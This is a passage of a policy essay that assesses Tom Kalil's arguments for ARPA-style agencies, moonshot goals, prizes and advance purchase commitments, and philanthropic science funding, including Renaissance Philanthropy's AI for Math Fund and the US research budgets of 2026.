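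Other histories also give more credit to the agencies that objected. Nextgov's *DARPA's Pandemic Prevention Platform* (2021) credits Wattendorf and several colleagues, but calls the role of NIH, BARDA and others "essential". The details of the objections come from Kalil, who says his emails would confirm how sceptical NIH was. The emergency request also included $238 million for NIH, $157 million for BARDA and $25 million for the FDA, so these agencies may have been protecting their own shares as well as doubting the science.

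The 2013 award is therefore better evidence for Kalil's view than the phone calls. DARPA could back Moderna from its own budget, starting with a small grant. In 2014 it needed the other agencies' consent, which it got with help from someone in the White House. But this is one success, and Kalil doesn't say how many of DARPA's other non-consensus bets failed.

### The spread of the model

Governments have copied DARPA many times. The US intelligence agencies got IARPA in 2006, and ARPA-E received its first money in 2009. Other copies never opened. Congress authorised one for agriculture in 2018 but had not funded it by January 2024, according to IFP.

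The Obama administration also proposed an agency for education, ARPA-ED, which Congress did not fund. Kalil worked in the White House science office at the time, but he doesn't mention the proposal in the 2024 interview or the 2025 article, and his part in it is unclear.

ARPA-H, the ARPA-style agency for health, dates from 2022 and had a budget of $1.5 billion in 2023, compared with about $4 billion for DARPA. In the 2025 article, Kalil named it alongside DARPA, ARPA-E and IARPA, and praised the bold goals their program managers set. The article, rather than Kalil, singled out two ARPA-H projects, one that aims to use AI to match every approved drug against every known disease and another that aims to print human organs on demand. The drug project suits Kalil's argument about AI because doctors already know a lot about the safety of approved drugs, which should make the predictions cheaper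 to test.

Britain announced ARIA in 2021 and formally established it in 2023 to fund risky research across many fields. Kalil said in 2024 that he had been "very impressed" by Ilan Gur, who then led the agency, and by the program directors it had recruited. Joshua Elliott, Renaissance Philanthropy's chief scientist, was a DARPA program manager from 2017 to 2023, according to Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. He runs a program for scientists and engineers who want to join an ARPA-style agency.

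In January 2026, Renaissance Philanthropy gave the Dutch government, which was considering an agency of its own, a comparison of the four American agencies that Kalil praised, ARIA, and Germany's SPRIND. Its main finding is that program managers need autonomy, because an agency reverts to ordinary grant-making when committees take back the decisions. Most of the agencies require only a light approval to start a program and then largely leave the manager alone. They are also small. DARPA has just over 200 government employees and about 100 program managers. The report recommends no single design, but it warns that early limits on hiring and contracts can push a new agency towards slow decisions by committee.

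Renaissance Philanthropy also described the state of the two younger agencies at the start of 2026. ARPA-H has broad legal powers and plans early for how hospitals and patients will get its inventions, but regulation, insurers' payment rules and hospital routines can matter more than technical progress. ARIA has a lot of autonomy by law, but it risks spreading itself too thinly, and its methods for getting inventions into use are still developing.

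The comparison describes how the agencies operate but does not evaluate their programs, so a Dutch minister could use it to learn how to build such an agency, but not to decide whether to build one. Renaissance Philanthropy's ties to ARIA also give it an interest in that decision.

### The case against more copies

John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt both managed programs at DARPA, and they think the United States has enough agencies like it. In *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2023, they argue that the country's real advantage is its ability to spread inventions. In the late 1800s it struggled to invent as quickly as Europe's great powers, but it was better at adopting new technology, and its economy grew remarkably fast. They don't think a new ARPA would change the fact that most academics now write for other academics, that large companies have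 closed their research laboratories, or that venture capital suits software and biotech better than hardware.

Some critics would prefer institutions like the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which gave aircraft makers blueprints, data tables and experimental results in the 1920s and 1930s. They group focused research organizations with copies of ARPA, and mention Convergent Research, which Kalil chairs.

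Like Paschkewitz and Patt, Kalil wants the government to promise to buy products that don't exist yet, and the shared datasets he wants for AI resemble the aeronautics committee's tables. But he also wants ARPA-style agencies. He told Hear This Idea that policymakers should carry different tools, such as a saw and a tape measure, rather than go around with a hammer looking for nails. This is a good answer if money and talent are plentiful. But Paschkewitz and Patt found it very hard to recruit people for DARPA who could carry ideas from one field to another, and each new agency would have to compete for them.

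The evidence that the model works is also thin. Russell wrote that there were too few agencies and too little data to know what makes one succeed. In their 2018 review of the research, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academics who had ever had access to DARPA's internal archives. ARPA-E's awards had produced more patents than similar awards from the rest of the Energy Department, and at least as many papers, but nobody could yet credit the agency with anything on the scale of the internet.

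ARPA-style agencies are hard to judge fairly because big successes are rare. Suppose one program in 50 transforms an industry, and an agency completes 40 programs in a decade. It would have a 45% chance of producing no such success. If worse managers halved the success rate, the chance would be 67%, so a decade without a breakthrough would reveal little about the managers' skill. Kalil's best reply is that one Moderna can pay for many failures. That is true, but supporters of a bad agency could also say this for years before anyone proved them wrong.

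Some evidence favours giving scientists more control over their research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, lets its scientists choose and change their research directions, and they publish more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose NIH grants define the aims in advance. ARPA-style agencies give researchers even less control than NIH grants do. Azoulay and colleagues reply that the program manager has the freedom to explore instead, which means that a weak manager does more damage.

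They think the model fits where the mission has measurable goals, the technology is young but already exists, and an obstacle keeps private companies from developing it. They doubt it would suit the BRAIN Initiative, one of the projects Kalil is proudest of, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain. They also note that drug companies have a well-established way to buy and develop promising inventions, which weakens the case for ARPA-H, at least for profitable drugs. Kalil's example of new antibiotics, which investors avoid because they see a poor market, is a better fit.

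Even a successful program needs someone to use the result. DARPA's customer is the armed forces, and the economist David Mowery told Congress in 2006 that having a single customer was essential to its success. *Getting the Most From New ARPAs*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises the same question about the civilian agencies. Azoulay and colleagues answer that the armed forces now buy only a small share of the world's computer chips, yet DARPA still influences chip technology. They conclude that a clear mission matters more than a single customer. But ARPA-E also has a clear mission, and it still needed a special team to help its inventions reach the market, an approach that a National Academies committee said the agency should rethink.

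Kalil's answer is to create the customer. During the pandemic the US government promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses of any Covid vaccine that worked, so even his favourite DARPA example had one very large buyer. An education agency would find this harder to arrange, because thousands of school districts decide what American schools buy.

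## How Kalil would set goals and divide the funding

Kalil uses the word moonshot for a goal that passes three tests, which he gave to the development news site Devex in September 2019 (Cheney, 2019, *Q&A*). The goal must help to solve an important economic, social or scientific problem, and it must have a clear finish line. There should also be a "why now?" story, meaning that something has changed to bring the goal within reach, such as a scientific insight, a cheaper technology, a new policy or a new business model.

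Kalil's standard example of a bad goal is teleportation. It is certainly ambitious, but nobody has any idea how to do it.

He gave a more promising example to Hear This Idea in 2024. A philanthropist was interested in ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Kalil told her that a single gene causes some versions of the disease and that scientists can now edit that gene with a tool called CRISPR. The pandemic had brought heavy investment in tiny fatty particles that might carry CRISPR into cells. Some doctors who do research have patients willing to donate their bodies to science, so drug discovery could start with humans instead of mice. Kalil said that something impossible five or ten years earlier might now be feasible.

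Kalil has a good answer to "why now?" for ALS, although in the same interview he mentioned an NIH prize for better ways to deliver gene editors inside the body, so delivery was evidently still unsolved. He didn't say what would count as success. "Cure ALS" would be too broad, since his argument covers only the forms caused by a single known gene. A better goal would be to halt the disease in patients with one particular mutation.

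Kalil thinks a goal that passes these tests can attract the people and money it needs and so become a self-fulfilling prophecy, as Moore's forecast did for chips. He compares it to a political organiser's announcement that a million people will march on Washington, which sometimes makes it happen. But he wants only some of the funding to go to moonshots. He told Cheney that a pension fund might put 5% of its money into venture capital and much of the rest into safer investments. For an aid donor, the safer investments are programs that have done well in rigorous evaluations.

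The 5% comes from the analogy and isn't a calculated target, but applying it would limit smaller donors to very few risky programs. A foundation with $1 billion to spend would have $50 million for risky work. An ARPA-style program with ten teams at $3 million each would cost $30 million, so the foundation could afford one program and part of another. That is too few to count on a rare success making up for the failures, unless several donors pool their money.

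### The BRAIN and nanotechnology initiatives

The BRAIN Initiative began when a group of neuroscientists proposed to do for their field what the Human Genome Project had done for genetics. The idea was hard to explain, so Kalil's team and President Obama's speechwriters summarized it as "Mapping the human brain", according to HKS Student Policy Review. Kalil needed the heads of NSF, DARPA and NIH to agree but could not compel them. All three agreed, and Obama announced the project in 2013.

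Congress normally funds research one year at a time, but in 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act set aside ten years of extra money for NIH's part of the BRAIN Initiative. Kalil cites this as something Congress almost never does. The table shows later funding in millions of dollars. The figures come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, the Society for Neuroscience's notice *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

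| Fiscal year | Regular budget | Cures Act money | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

In 2023 the Cures Act money rose by $298 million and Congress cut the regular budget by $238 million, so four-fifths of the increase replaced money that BRAIN already had. The Cures Act money fell the next year, as the law had scheduled, but Congress did not restore the regular budget. The ten years end with fiscal 2026, leaving a gap of $195 million for 2027. In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million to fill it, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*.

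The slogan attracted far more money than most research programs get, but the ten-year promise gave less protection than it seemed to. BRAIN also does poorly on Kalil's second test. The Human Genome Project was over when scientists had read the sequence, but "mapping the human brain" doesn't specify how detailed the map should be, so nobody can say how much is left to do.

Kalil told Hear This Idea that the federal investment in the National Nanotechnology Initiative had "definitely" been worth it, citing a study that put revenue from products using nanotechnology at between $67 billion and $83 billion in 2022 alone. The podcast's hosts call it a $40 billion initiative. Over roughly a quarter of a century, that is about $1.6 billion a year, so the return looks very large.

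But revenue includes the cost of making the products, and some of those products would have sold nearly as well without nanotechnology. Companies and other governments also paid for much of the research, and the federal government would have funded some of its own share without a special initiative. Suppose nanotechnology added a third of the $75 billion, or $25 billion, in value. If the initiative deserves credit for a tenth of that, it produces a respectable $2.5 billion a year. If it deserves credit for 1%, it produces only $250 million. Kalil didn't estimate the initiative's share, so his figure shows that nanotechnology is a real industry but not that the initiative paid off.

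His better evidence is a list of uses: cancer drugs that target tumours, nanocrystals in displays, and chips with hundreds of billions of transistors. He says the public rarely notices them because they improve familiar products. He also says he would do some things differently with hindsight, but doesn't say what. He doesn't report how close anyone has come to the sugar-cube library or the other goals he used to promote the initiative in the 1990s. If clear finish lines matter, somebody should check whether those goals have been met.

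### Paying for success

Kalil became interested in prizes in the late 1990s, when he came across *Longitude*, a book about the reward the British Parliament offered for a way to measure longitude at sea. He wondered why the US government wasn't doing the same, and helped DARPA get the legal power to offer prizes. He has since widened the idea to conditional commitments, which are promises to pay only if somebody achieves a stated result, such as prizes and agreements to buy products that don't exist yet.

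Kalil complains that the government makes financial commitments contingent on failure but almost never on success. By his figure, it has guaranteed loans worth trillions of dollars, and it pays the debt when a borrower goes bankrupt. He says he has yet to meet a policymaker who defends the imbalance.

Suppose a company wants to build a $100 million plant to make fuel by an untested method, and has a 50% chance of success. If the government guarantees the company's loan, it pays $100 million only if the plant fails. If the government instead promises $100 million for a working plant, it pays only if the plant works. Either way, it spends $50 million on average.

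A lender with a full government guarantee has little reason to check whether the method is sound, whereas investors hoping for the $100 million reward lose their own money if it isn't. But those investors would be spending $100 million for a 50% chance of getting it back. Unless they also expect to profit from selling the fuel, the government would have to offer $200 million for them to break even on average.

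Kalil's contrast is therefore a bit unfair to loan guarantees, which also exist to help projects succeed and cost the taxpayer nothing when they do. It is more convincing when several teams might try different methods, because the government would pay only the winner of a prize but could end up paying for every losing team if it guaranteed their loans.

He usually cites three successes, and the government paid very different amounts upfront in each. DARPA's races for self-driving cars were closest to a pure prize. No car finished the first race in 2004, so DARPA kept its $1 million. The next year it paid $2 million to a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun. Kalil says that Google's Larry Page was at the finish line and "promptly acquired the winning team", which led to Waymo. Thrun did lead Google's car project, but it didn't start until 2009, so "promptly" is an exaggeration. The teams also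 benefited from decades of robotics research that DARPA and others had funded in the ordinary way. In 2007, DARPA gave some entrants in another race up to $1 million each in advance.

Kalil acknowledges that NASA's deal with SpaceX combined two kinds of payment. NASA agreed to buy flights to the International Space Station, but starting in 2006 it also paid SpaceX about $396 million for reaching milestones in developing its rocket and capsule. Some of the milestones were design reviews, which SpaceX passed years before its first cargo flight to the station in 2012.

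Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid vaccine program, included both types of deal. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Moderna also got a purchase agreement, but the government had already committed about $955 million to developing and testing its vaccine. Kalil describes the two companies together, as if the promise to buy had been enough for both. Pfizer was large enough to pay for its own trials, whereas Moderna had never sold a product.

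Small teams usually need money up front. Chou and Brammer wrote for Renaissance Philanthropy that science companies often need $5 million to $10 million just to show that an idea works. Kalil's solution is a "marketplace for outcomes", in which a government promises to pay for a result and private investors fund the teams that try to achieve it. This could work for a new antibiotic, for example, if investors trust a future government to keep the promise.

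The buyer must also be able to say exactly what it wants, as it could with a vaccine or a flight to the space station. That makes a promise to buy harder to write when nobody knows what the solution will look like. Chou and Brammer give the example of a $1.5 billion promise in 2009 to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which they credit with saving about 700,000 lives by 2020. The product was well defined, and drug companies had already done most of the science.

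### What Kalil wants from philanthropy

Kalil thinks philanthropists' great advantage is flexibility. They don't need 60 votes in the Senate or a quick profit to try something new. They can give grants, invest in companies and campaign for policy changes, all in pursuit of the same goal.

He sees the best opportunities where governments have little reason to act. American taxpayers are unlikely to pay for much research on crops for a hotter climate in sub-Saharan Africa. Governments also tend to buy more powerful scientific instruments rather than cheaper ones. While Kalil was at Schmidt Futures, it supported Manu Prakash, a Stanford researcher who had made a $3 microscope. Kalil says funders of climate research pay to predict how a melting West Antarctic ice sheet would raise sea levels, but not to find out whether anyone could do something about it.

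Donors still need to know what to fund, and Kalil thinks scientists underrate how much they could help. Most scientists he meets tell him to fund their own laboratories. He is looking for "field strategists", who work backwards from what is holding up a whole field to what would move it forward. In neuroscience, for instance, researchers can't measure or alter brain activity in all the ways they would like, so a strategist would ask which new tools could let them do so. Kalil encouraged Ed Boyden and Adam Marblestone to write *Architecting Discovery*, an article about this approach.

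He calls the broader activity agenda-setting, which means saying where a field is today, where it should be and how to get there. He said on the Hear This Idea podcast that it is inexpensive but hard to do well, and that it has become more valuable because more people can now afford to back a good idea. A persuasive strategist could pick the wrong bottleneck, and funding could then pull a whole field toward it. Kalil doesn't explain how a donor without scientific training could spot the mistake.

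Kalil is surely right that the rich could give more. In 2024, Matt Clancy told him that about 2,000 American families have more than half a billion dollars each and give away slightly over 1% of their wealth a year. They could more than double that without getting poorer in dollar terms, if they invested the rest. Kalil replied that many are still running companies and raising families, and expect to deal with philanthropy when they retire. He said others still think of themselves as financiers, or have seen the press attack people who give and decided they don't need that. The delay bothers him most for problems like pandemics and climate change, where it matters when the solution arrives, but he is happy to wait for an explanation of why the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

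Kalil talks to donors for a living, so this account is believable, but he also has an interest in it because donors who are too busy to run a foundation are natural clients for Renaissance Philanthropy. By May 2026 he was putting more weight on a different obstacle. He told Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) that more capital was available than ever before, but too few institutions could use it well. He doesn't mention the simpler explanation that many rich people would rather keep their money.

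### The AI for Math Fund

Renaissance Philanthropy uses thesis-driven funds, each with a fixed lifetime and built on one argument about what would advance a field. An expert runs each fund, and several donors can contribute without hiring their own staff. Kalil calls the aim "the equivalent of venture capital for public good".

The AI for Math Fund, for example, is based on the thesis that mathematics needs shared tools and datasets that no single university or company has a reason to build, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*. The founding donor is XTX Markets, a trading firm that uses machine learning to forecast prices. Renaissance Philanthropy announced the fund with $9 million in December 2024. In September 2025, it awarded twice that amount, $18 million, to 29 projects, an average of about $620,000 each.

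One winning team, at MIT, is connecting a large database of number theory to Mathlib, Lean's public library, according to MIT News. Another, from UCLA and Princeton, is developing algorithms that search for proofs and will try them on Sidorenko's conjecture, an open problem, according to UCLA Computer Science. In March 2026 XTX added $13.5 million, bringing the total to $31.5 million, according to Renaissance Philanthropy (2026). Most of the new money will fund one- or two-year grants of $100,000 to $1 million, with decisions due in August. Winners must make their code, data and results open to everyone, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*.

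Kalil said in the March announcement that many of the first winners were "setting the standard" for how AI will transform mathematical research. The announcement describes their work but doesn't mention any theorem they had proved or how many mathematicians use their tools. These omissions aren't damning, because the winners had held their grants for only six months. But AI companies' own models then produced the major mathematical results of 2026, which makes the fund's contribution harder to see.

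The strongest argument for this kind of philanthropy is indirect. Many of those results rely on Lean, and Renaissance Philanthropy hosts a separate project that pays professional reviewers to help Mathlib's volunteers keep up. XTX's founder, Alex Gerko, gave $10 million in 2025 to that project and to a new interface for Lean. Lean and Mathlib existed long before these gifts, so the donors can't take credit for them, but paying for their upkeep fits the thesis well. Renaissance Philanthropy could help people judge the fund itself by publishing how often mathematicians and AI companies use what the 29 projects build.

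Renaissance Philanthropy as a whole has grown fast. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts $214 million in the organisation's first year and $533 million after two, with 22 programs and funds. About half, $268 million, was for programs it manages, and it "unlocked" the other $265 million for other organisations. Renaissance doesn't say how much of this the donors would have given anyway. The newest grants are from the Open Source for Science Fund, which supports open-source software. On 30 November 2026, the fund's *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026) announced $10.1 million over two years for 18 projects in the life sciences.

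### Dividing the work in 2026

When Kalil interviewed Dorothy Chou of Google DeepMind about Google.org's $30 million challenge for AI in science, he asked her who should fund what. Her answer follows.

Chou thinks governments should pay for work that takes a long time and benefits everyone, such as basic datasets, shared facilities and training scientists. Philanthropists can move faster than governments and accept more uncertainty than most investors. She thinks they should fund work that is too applied for a research grant but has no clear route to profit, including laboratory tests of AI predictions. Venture capital should come in once the idea is reasonably clear and the question is how well a company can carry it out. Some projects, such as using AI to find drugs for tropical diseases whose sufferers can't pay much, need a combination of funders.

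She hopes the Google.org challenge will show other funders which scientific problems suit AI and where projects get stuck, if the organisers publish an honest account of what they learn. Her division of labour is sensible and fits Kalil's view that governments underfund shared resources for AI. It would also suit her employer, which could train its models on the publicly funded datasets.

The plan depends on governments doing their part, a role that Chou told Renaissance Philanthropy public funders have "largely abdicated" in recent years. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science, which would go to 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The same day, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion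 to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The $5 billion comes from the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies, so much of it may otherwise have gone to other research.

Congress has not yet settled NSF's budget for 2027. The White House asked for $3.96 billion, down from $8.75 billion in 2026. A House committee proposed $7 billion and the Senate's bill $8.83 billion, a slight increase, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a November analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. If Congress accepted the White House's request, donors could not make up the difference. The cut to NSF alone would be $4.8 billion a year, about nine times what Renaissance Philanthropy says it mobilised in two years.

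The government is also trying some of what Kalil recommends. In 2026, NSF launched X-Labs, a $1.5 billion program for large scientific bets. *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the federal government. Its head is Adam Russell, the veteran of ARPA-style agencies who wants them to learn more from failure.

### Who gets to choose

If rich people pay for more research, they also decide more of what scientists study. "In philanthropy, no one gets elected," the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich said in *How Tech Billionaires Are Disrupting Biomedical Science* (Portside, 2026), a reprint of Heidi Ledford's article in *Nature*. Ledford adds that many programs promote the technology that made their donors rich, and that money for longevity research may mostly help the wealthy. Nonprofits, including philanthropies, funded about $25 billion of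 American research in 2024, or 11% of the total by one estimate.

Kalil hasn't answered Reich directly. But when Clancy asked in 2024 whether philanthropy was a second-best substitute for public funding, Kalil said there were plenty of gaps between what governments do and what they should do. If governments ever filled them all, he would consider it "a high-class problem".

This is a good reason to welcome the money. A donor who pays for a cheap microscope doesn't deprive anyone of a vaccine. But someone has to decide what counts as a gap, and a legislature may have left one on purpose. For example, Renaissance Philanthropy's Arctic Stabilization Initiative is developing ways to intervene in the climate, and the people who would live with the consequences have no vote on the work.

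Kalil also wants donors to do more than fill gaps. He told Cheney that philanthropists can set an agenda that influences much larger investments, and his organisation helps ARIA attract private money to its public programs. The better this works, the more donors' choices also steer taxpayers' money. Kalil's own tests offer a partial safeguard, because if a donor announces what would count as success, outsiders can check whether it was achieved, though they would still have no say in choosing it.
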